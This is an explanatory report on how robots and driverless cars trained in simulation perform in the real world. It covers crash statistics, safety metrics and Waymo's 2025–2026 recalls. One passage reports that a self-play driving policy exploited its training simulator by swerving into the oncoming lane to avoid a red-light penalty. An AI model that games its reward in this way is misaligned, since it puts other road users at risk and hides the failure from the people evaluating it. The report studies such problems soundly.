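A slower policy would have put less strain on both the sensor and the cable. The sensors worked well enough until the policy flew the drone too hard, so checking them on a gentle flight could have missed both problems. The team fixed the sensor problem by having the drone rely on a model of its own motion whenever the sensor reached its limit. The drone then completed three out of three flights, which is far too few to show that the problem is gone.

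Simulators can sometimes predict crashes too. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone had to cross three indoor obstacle courses without touching anything, and it succeeded in 14 of 17 flights. It had little trouble with poles and more with plants and stacked blocks, as it had in simulation.

### Walking and humanoid robots

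In *OmniXtreme* (2026), a single policy controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid as it did flips, handsprings and breakdance moves. It succeeded in 143 of 157 real-world trials, or 91 percent. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in or a safety system stopped the robot, which is a stricter test than staying upright. Flips failed in 2 of 55 trials, and a group of other acrobatic moves failed in 3 of 15.

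The motors were the main difficulty. Simulators often let a motor produce its full torque at any speed, while a real motor produces less torque as it turns faster. Without a realistic limit in training, flips on the real robot were unstable. With that limit and more domain randomization, the acrobatic moves still failed, mostly because the robot's electrical protection stopped them. When the robot absorbs a hard landing, its motors act as brakes and send power back into the system. The team solved this by penalising hard braking during training.

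Shutting down protects the electronics, but a robot that loses power while landing will probably fall. A safeguard for one part of the robot can therefore endanger the rest of it or someone standing nearby.

Screening movements in simulation can work well. The 177 movements that the G1 completed in *Sample, Simulate, Select* had all passed a simulated risk check and met a minimum pelvis height. In tests of two kneeling movements slightly below that height, the robot became unstable both times and did not recover. The robot's tilt in simulation was also a good predictor of which movements the operator would judge unstable. With no falls in 177 trials, a fall rate above about 1.7 percent is implausible for movements like these. However, each movement had only one trial, so there is little evidence about how reliably the robot could repeat any of them.

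*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator of the Digit robot using recordings from the real robot. Under its original policy, Digit fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no successful backward steps. The researchers also couldn't find any simulator settings that reproduced the fall. Their method needs a policy that already works fairly well on the real robot, so it can't be used in some of the cases where a correction would be most useful.

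Falls also tend to have more than one cause. *SafeFall* (2025) identifies six factors from hardware experiments and notes that they rarely occur alone. For example, a robot might slip while its controller is responding late, or be pushed after its sensors have drifted. A test that introduces one problem at a time could therefore miss many of the falls that happen in practice.

### Transferring success without transferring safety

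Policies trained in simulation have a strong record on real hardware. They win drone races, perform backflips and handle unfamiliar objects. In *AGILE* (2026), policies for all five humanoid tasks worked on real robots, but the team had no motion-capture system, so it could only demonstrate the results, not measure them.

Kim and colleagues argue that a record of success on hardware may not show that a robot is safe, because a policy can keep succeeding in the real world while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds there. A robot's success rate would not fall if it placed objects as accurately as it did in simulation but pressed on them much too hard, or if it still avoided collisions but lost the spare room it needs to recover from a mistake.

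Detecting these problems requires measuring more than success. Kim and colleagues suggest recording quantities such as peak force, slipping and the time a robot spends pressing too hard. One test in their survey fails any trial in which the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three steps in a row, even if the robot is doing the task correctly.

*OopsieVerse* (2026) trained two policies in simulation to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour water into a cup, using information about damage to objects for only one of them. On a real robot arm, the two policies completed the task 14 and 15 times in 20 trials each. But the policy trained with damage information did so without visible damage, spills or unsafe contact 13 times, and the other only once. Measuring task completion alone would have missed this difference. The result is also encouraging because the safer behavior carried over from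 simulation, at least in two tasks where the robot received the objects' positions directly.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, compared success and safety across a wider range of conditions. They ran three policies in four settings, with 30 runs of each combination in simulation and 30 on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but 0.09, or almost no relationship, for rates of safety violations.

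Part of that contrast may come from the measurements. With 30 runs, a policy with a true violation rate of 10 percent could easily show a rate anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged violations in the real runs while a program judged them in simulation. The study is therefore better evidence that simulated violation rates need checking than that they are always worthless.

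Simulation showed what kind of harm to expect. One policy tended to knock an object over before opening a drawer in simulation, and it did the same on the real arm. The simulated results also ranked the three policies correctly by how often they finished a task safely. An engineer could use such results to choose between policies or decide which accidents to guard against. But to check a policy against its cost budget, the engineer also needs to know how often it knocks the object over in the real world.

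## Judging a driving system developed partly in simulation

Most robot laboratories run no more than a few hundred real trials, too few to measure how often a policy does serious harm. A driving company can collect far more evidence. By June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271.3 million miles in five US areas with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's software goes through simulated crashes long before it carries passengers, but it also learns from real driving, so its record reflects the whole development process, not just simulation.

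### From replayed recordings to driverless cars

A driving system usually goes through several kinds of test, and the later ones expose more people to its mistakes. Companies keep using the earlier tests after launch because every software update needs testing.

| Stage | What surrounds the car | Who or what bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Road users who repeat what they did on the day | Nobody during the replay, though the original drive put people at risk |
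| Invented or adversarial scenes | Road users who do whatever an engineer or program chooses | Nobody |
| Self-play | Copies of the policy itself | Nobody |
| Generated worlds | Scenes and sensor readings produced by a learned model | Nobody |
| Closed track | Real vehicles and props in staged events | Test staff and equipment |
| Supervised driving | Real traffic, with a person ready to take over | The test driver and other road users |
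| Driverless service | Real traffic within set operating limits | Passengers and other road users |

A replayed recording is realistic only while the car does what the original car did. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver, the recorded car behind keeps moving as recorded and drives through the simulated one, so engineers can't tell whether a real driver would have stopped. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to you. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users do react, but this requires a model of how people react, which can be wrong.

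Engineers can also test the software in simulations of real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative about how well the software handles emergencies, because staying sober and within the speed limit would be enough to avoid many of the crashes that human drivers start.

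Supervision on real roads reduces the risk but does not remove it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, counted 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In 25 of them, the automation was driving under human supervision. The cyclists and pedestrians around a driverless taxi, unlike its passengers, have no say in whether they are exposed to the risk.

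### Learning to drive wholly in simulation

The clearest case of a policy that learned to drive without any real driving comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy against copies of itself. One fairly small neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 of them in each of 38,400 simulated worlds.

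Each copy of the driving system had to reach a series of destinations, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The team set the size of these rewards and penalties at random for each copy, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. No copy could see the others' rewards and penalties, so each had to learn to cope with drivers it couldn't predict.

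The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

The team then tested the policy in three other simulators without further training, and it beat the best previous score in each. In CARLA, it drove routes with hand-designed hazards. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic and simulate the next 8 to 14 seconds, with most of the other cars following simple rules. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios.

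Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every Waymax collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In more than half, a simulated car made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's car. In most of the others, two road users already overlapped when the scenario began. If they are right, the raw collision count reflects the test simulator more than the policy's driving.

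In the best-known result, from Gigaflow, the trained policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison does not show that the policy is safer than people, because the team made the test easier by reducing the random disturbances in the cars' motion and letting the policy act more often. They also set every simulated driver to put safety first, whereas human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

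None of these results came from a real car. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, although the recordings in nuPlan and Waymax contained some real sensing errors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the policy would have to transfer to the physical world before anyone could claim that self-play works there.

One attempt to prepare a similar policy for a real city shows some of the difficulties. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run one on a real car. On one set of CARLA routes, the policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. The scores are weak evidence against self-play in general, because the networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less simulated driving (630 and 57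 years).

In the training simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and touching the line incurred a penalty. One policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that the team reviewed. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. A real car that did this could meet oncoming traffic head-on, even though its simulated record showed no penalty for running the light.

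The same team found that transfer between simulators depended on domain randomization. Their policies made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator until the team varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration.

A policy trained only with copies of itself may also adopt habits that people don't share. For instance, the copies might all learn to merge into gaps that a human driver would try to close. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and trains them with a reward for human-like driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds human data to self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow's reliance on synthetic maps, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images. These changes address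 real shortcomings, but a policy can do well on recorded images without ever having controlled a real car.

Self-play is already part of commercial development. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its driving policy with a combination of self-play and real driving data. On the truck, the policy generates several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. This layer is a shield of the kind used on robots, so the company is not relying on self-play alone.

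### Waymo's simulators and its real driving

Waymo's newest simulator generates the scene and the sensor readings together. Waymo (2026) built this world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to produce interactive 3D environments. Waymo's version also produces lidar readings, the laser distance measurements that its cars use alongside camera and radar data.

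Engineers can change a simulated scene by altering the car's actions, moving other road users or describing a change in words. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what might have happened if it had gone first. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. The model can produce events that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

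A generated scene can look convincing but misrepresent how a vehicle skids or how a frightened driver reacts. Waymo's announcement of the world model contains demonstrations but no measurements of such errors. The errors may be impossible to measure in the strangest scenes, such as an encounter with an elephant, because Waymo has few, if any, real lidar recordings to compare them with.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving software both by reinforcement learning in simulation and with data from its fleet. A program called the Critic searches real drives for poor decisions, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Engineers test the revised software in simulation before deciding whether to release it. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars now supply far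 more data than they do.

Waymo's software does not rely on zero-shot transfer. The company says that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience on real roads. Gaining part of that experience exposes the public to software that is still improving, although each version must first pass a release review.

The driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, so they could share the same errors. If that model predicts cyclists' behavior wrongly, the simulator may generate unrealistic cyclists, the driver may learn to rely on their behavior and the Critic may approve the result. Waymo acknowledges a related danger, saying that a weak critic would leave the driver "grading its own homework". Real driving can expose a shared error because the model doesn't control how real cyclists behave.

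On the road, a separate validation layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that look unsafe. Waymo calls the layer independent, although the large model also supplies some of the signals used for validation. The layer should catch many bad plans, but it may not catch those caused by something the car's sensors or models missed.

### Checking a simulator against the road

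Simulated tests can be wrong in two ways. The dangerous error is to miss a failure that would happen on the road, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence. The other is a false alarm, a failure that happens only in the simulator. False alarms waste engineers' time, and fixing them can make a car worse if it learns to avoid dangers that don't exist.

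The most direct way to check a simulator's realism is to run the same software through the same situation in the simulator and on a real road or track, then compare what the car does. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 percent on tests like this. Waymo told Axios that its world model was its most realistic yet by internal benchmarks. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

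A second check compares overall patterns instead of individual drives. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, describes a standard that requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in speeds, following distances, yielding, near misses, and the rate, type and severity of crashes. This comparison can reveal errors that a few paired tests would miss, but matching patterns don't show that simulated drivers would respond correctly to a car that behaves in a new way.

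Engineers also need to check more than one part of the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. Although 94 percent reported some validation or measurement, only 61, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator with nearly perfect camera images may still understate stopping distances. The reviewers add that building a simulator from real data does not prove that it predicts real behaviour, so this must be tested separately.

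A simulator's predictions of rare events are the hardest to check because there are few real examples. Judging by Waymo's published rates, its 271.3 million driverless miles included three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. With only three events, the expected number over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so a simulator that predicted one such crash and another that predicted eight would both be consistent with the record. A realism score that mostly reflects ordinary driving can't show which simulator is right either, because serious crashes happen only about once in 90 million miles.

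Engineers can use near misses instead, since they are much more common. But this assumes that near misses turn into crashes as often in the simulator as on the road, which depends on how people behave in the last second or two. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared real crashes with those produced by several simulators. Real drivers tended to brake harder as the collision approached. In two of the simulators, the other drivers mostly accelerated into the conflict. Software trained against such drivers might learn to act as if other cars will drive into it, and miss chances to cooperate with a driver who is already trying to stop.

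Paired tests can't fill this gap, because nobody can stage a realistic high-speed crash with an unsuspecting driver. Tests on a closed track with dummies and remote-controlled targets can show whether the car brakes in time, but they provide little evidence about how other people would react.

### Deciding what to release

Waymo uses simulation as one part of its release decision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company runs each candidate version through a set of conflict scenarios, scores the collisions and expected serious injuries, and compares the totals with thresholds set in advance. One benchmark is a model of a human driver who is sober, awake and looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. When the operating limits change, engineers review which scenarios they can carry over and which they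 need to add.

This test covers only part of the process. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for deciding whether a system is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the criteria cover performance in the intended location, known risks and the monitoring needed to find new ones. The company applies them to major software updates, new areas and new vehicles. An internal steering committee and an internal safety board review the evidence. Waymo has also monitored its cars after approval since at least 2020, when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described how it checks whether they meet the standards the approval relied on.

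The result is a judgement that the remaining risk is reasonable, not a mathematical guarantee like the one in Tangri and Calliess's release test, which assumes unchanging conditions. That assumption would rarely hold for a whole driving system. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the people making the judgement. In the journal version, Favaro (2026) cautions that the criteria work only alongside good safety management and suitable company culture, so another developer could adopt the same checklist and be much less safe.

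Waymo has widened its operating limits gradually. According to the IIHS, Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Each expansion puts a new group of road users at risk, but Waymo can use what it learned in previous cities. That experience is more useful in another warm city with wide streets than in one with icy hills.

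### Fleet crash rates and their critics

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures run to June 2026 and cover surface streets.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
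| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

Waymo plots its confidence intervals as error bars without printing the numbers, so the intervals in the table were calculated separately, using crash counts inferred from Waymo's rates and treating the human rates as exact. They therefore include only the uncertainty from the small number of Waymo crashes, not any error in the comparison with human drivers.

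Comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers takes some care. Waymo counts its crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

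Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes it assumes people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage look slightly smaller than it is.

Driverless taxis sometimes run empty, with no one inside to be hurt, but this can't explain much of the difference in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Newer cars are also safer than old ones, but a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92 percent fewer than all human-driven cars.

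Waymo wrote this analysis of its own product, though its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) ran a more independent test in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study in which they also counted the supervised crashes. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

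The 68 percent figure is based on 64 driverless crashes, and its 95 percent interval is roughly 59 to 75 percent, calculated as in the table. It also depends on how the researchers judged each report. The study is not completely independent, because the researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage and Waymo lists the IIHS among its research partners.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes and the IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The analyses counted different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts may also contribute to the difference. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. The overall reduction of 68 percent therefore doesn't apply to every city.

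Critics object more to the data than to the arithmetic. Hughes (2026) complained in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The IIHS agrees that the federal reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable because someone has to read every report.

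US rules also don't require companies to publish their mileage. The IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Waymo's good record is therefore no evidence of how safe the rest of the industry is.

### What a low average can hide

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on these streets. Even the least favourable end of each interval in the table is a large reduction, and only a very large error in the human crash rates would reverse the result. But the human average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to compare against, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

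The average also combines very different kinds of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its total. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front, so in most of these crashes another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. The counts can't show how often the Waymo had braked in a way a human driver would not have expected.

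The totals omit some harms. To match the police data, Waymo leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car. If a taxi stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count. Blocking an ambulance doesn't count either, unless it leads to a crash with the taxi. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

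The figures cover only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drove on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. The published comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. A low crash rate in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a Minneapolis winter, just as a policy's record in one simulator may do little to predict its performance in another.

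Waymo's safety record doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because the results also depend on its sensors, detailed maps, validation layer, cautious operating limits, data from real driving, and staff who can remotely advise a car in ambiguous situations. Another company could train its system on billions of simulated miles and have a much worse record.

A good average can also hide a bad software update, because Waymo combines the crashes of every version it has released. If a new version made serious crashes ten times as likely, there would still be about a 58 percent chance of no serious crash in its first 5 million miles. Even if one happened, the total for the fleet would rise only from three to four. Engineers would have to look for the problem in more frequent events, such as minor collisions, near misses and traffic violations.

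## Diagnosing road failures after a release

When a robotaxi does something dangerous on a public road, engineers have to find the cause before anyone can say whether better simulation would have prevented it. Some of the evidence is public in the United States, where a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its fleet, so a recall usually means sending the cars new software or restricting where they may drive. The company filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Most of the events behind them involved no collision, so they would hardly affect the fleet's crash rate.

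A recall is evidence of a safety defect, but it doesn't prove a reality gap. The simulator may have lacked the scene or misrepresented it. But the car may also have misread a scene the simulator reproduced well, or read it correctly and followed a bad rule. In other cases, a fallback meant to keep people safe causes the harm.

Engineers can narrow down the cause of a failure by rebuilding the event in the simulator and rerunning the released software on it. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, the simulator could have revealed the problem, but the release tests either left out that scene or didn't score the behaviour as a failure. If the simulated car behaves well, something in the simulator differs from the road. Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and freeway construction include no such rerun, so outsiders can judge the causes only from the company's descriptions.

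### Driving past stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the fault. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

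The old features caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it. A simulated school bus that stayed at the kerb for long enough might have exposed it, but Waymo does not state whether its release tests included one. The most likely diagnosis is therefore a bad rule triggered by a prediction error. The simulator may have contributed if its buses behaved differently from real ones, but the filing contains no evidence of that.

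Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet received the release. The first cars got a fix on 5 November. According to NHTSA, cars with Waymo's system were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the fleet drove roughly 12 million miles between those dates. Waymo linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the fault. That is about one citation per million miles, too rare for a short period of ordinary test driving to reveal.

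### What "successful validation" meant

Waymo wrote that it deployed the fix "following successful validation" but did not describe the validation. It probably included simulation, because Waymo normally tests revised software in simulation before release. The timing also suggests simulation, because a company committee decided on 30 October to release the fix outside the normal schedule and deployment began six days later. That left little time to encounter many stopped school buses on real roads. But the engineers had identified the fault earlier in October and may have started testing then. They could also have used replayed recordings or a staged bus on a closed track.

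The fix instructed the software not to prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. All affected cars had it by 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company claimed only that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

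The school district in Austin, Texas, had already complained that the problem was continuing. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. In one case, a student was still in the road.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

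This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 over the next 25 school weeks, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost half. To measure any improvement, NHTSA would need counts of incidents and of encounters with stopped school buses, both before and after the fix.

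Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and most school buses don't run in the summer.

### A wrong answer from a person

Some of the later incidents may have had different causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

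The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

Here the car's first response was correct. The failure came from the fallback, which allowed the car to pass the bus after one mistaken answer. The software may also have had a perception problem, since it needed help with a bus whose signals were active in clear daylight. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it did not explain in its preliminary account why the worker answered incorrectly.

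A simulator that tests only the driving software would not reveal this kind of mistake. If the simulator supplies the correct answer whenever the car asks for help, asking will always look safe. Engineers would have to simulate wrong and late answers too, at rates measured from real remote workers.

### Slowing down for a flood

The flood recall began with one event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads, where a car that enters deep water can lose control.

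The car detected the water at least partly, so the likely cause is the rule for responding to it. But slowing down may have been a deliberate compromise, because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. If only one in 50 patches of water that the software flags as possibly impassable really is, a car that stopped for all of them would make 49 needless stops for every necessary one, and each stop would risk a crash from behind.

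Perception could still have contributed, because detecting water is easier than judging its depth. The simulator could also have been wrong. If simulated cars kept their grip in water deep enough to float a real car, slowing down would have looked safe in every test. Waymo's newest simulator can generate a tornado, but that doesn't show whether anyone had tested this software on a flooded 40-mile-per-hour road. The filing describes no earlier validation of the cars' response to floods, and the record isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

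On the day of the event, before it had a final remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to tighten its cars' operating limits, keeping them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This remedy was interim, and in a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final one.

The interim limits did not solve the problem. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist (2026) attributes to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. A limit based on weather and maps works only if the company can predict where the water will be. A sudden storm can flood a road before anyone updates the map, and a car already on that road must still be able to detect the water and stop.

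### Entering closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures continued despite several attempts to fix them. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing ramp closures and entered planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. In the June recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

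On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to the filing, the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

The "and/or" leaves the diagnosis open. The problem is a bad rule if a car recognises the cones but swerves between them to avoid a slow truck, and perception if it doesn't recognise the closure. Waymo says its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, which suggests a perception problem, although better advance information about closures could also have kept the cars out of the closed areas.

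Waymo's remedy covered both possibilities. According to its July amendment to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), new software helped the cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones a higher priority than other hazards and slowed a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the new software by 29 June.

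Some of these precautions could fail together. Giving construction zones a higher priority and slowing down inside them both require the car to detect that it may be in one. If it misses the cones, neither precaution helps. A shield built from a faulty simulator has a similar problem, because it repeats the simulator's mistakes. Advance information about closures doesn't depend on the car's sensors, but it covers only the closures that road crews plan and report accurately.

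Cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of these entries.

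The problem returned, so the June remedy was incomplete. Its return does not show which part failed, or whether the cars did well in simulated construction zones before they went back on freeways. The June and July filings contain no reference to simulation.

The fleet shares most of its software, so one mistake can produce several incidents in quick succession. If all seven Bay Area cars met the same arrangement of cones, their incidents are evidence about only one scene, which makes it harder to estimate how common the underlying problem is. A fleet can also have a safeguard that a single robot can't, because the first car to enter a closed lane could trigger a warning that keeps the others away.

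### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, barred Waymo from freeways. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, and that the California halt was its second there in 2026.

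The DMV's main example was three cars that entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, while accounts of Waymo's filing describe a three-car entry on 9 November. There may have been two such events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

The DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked its way.

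The traffic break may be the best candidate for a scene missing from simulation. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police. A driving policy that had never encountered one might treat the patrol car as an erratic vehicle to overtake. But software trained on simulated traffic breaks could make the same mistake if it failed to recognise the police car, or if its rules favoured overtaking slow traffic. Neither the DMV's reasons nor the news reports establish which explanation is correct.

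### The November recalls and the vehicle counts

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second recall came after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

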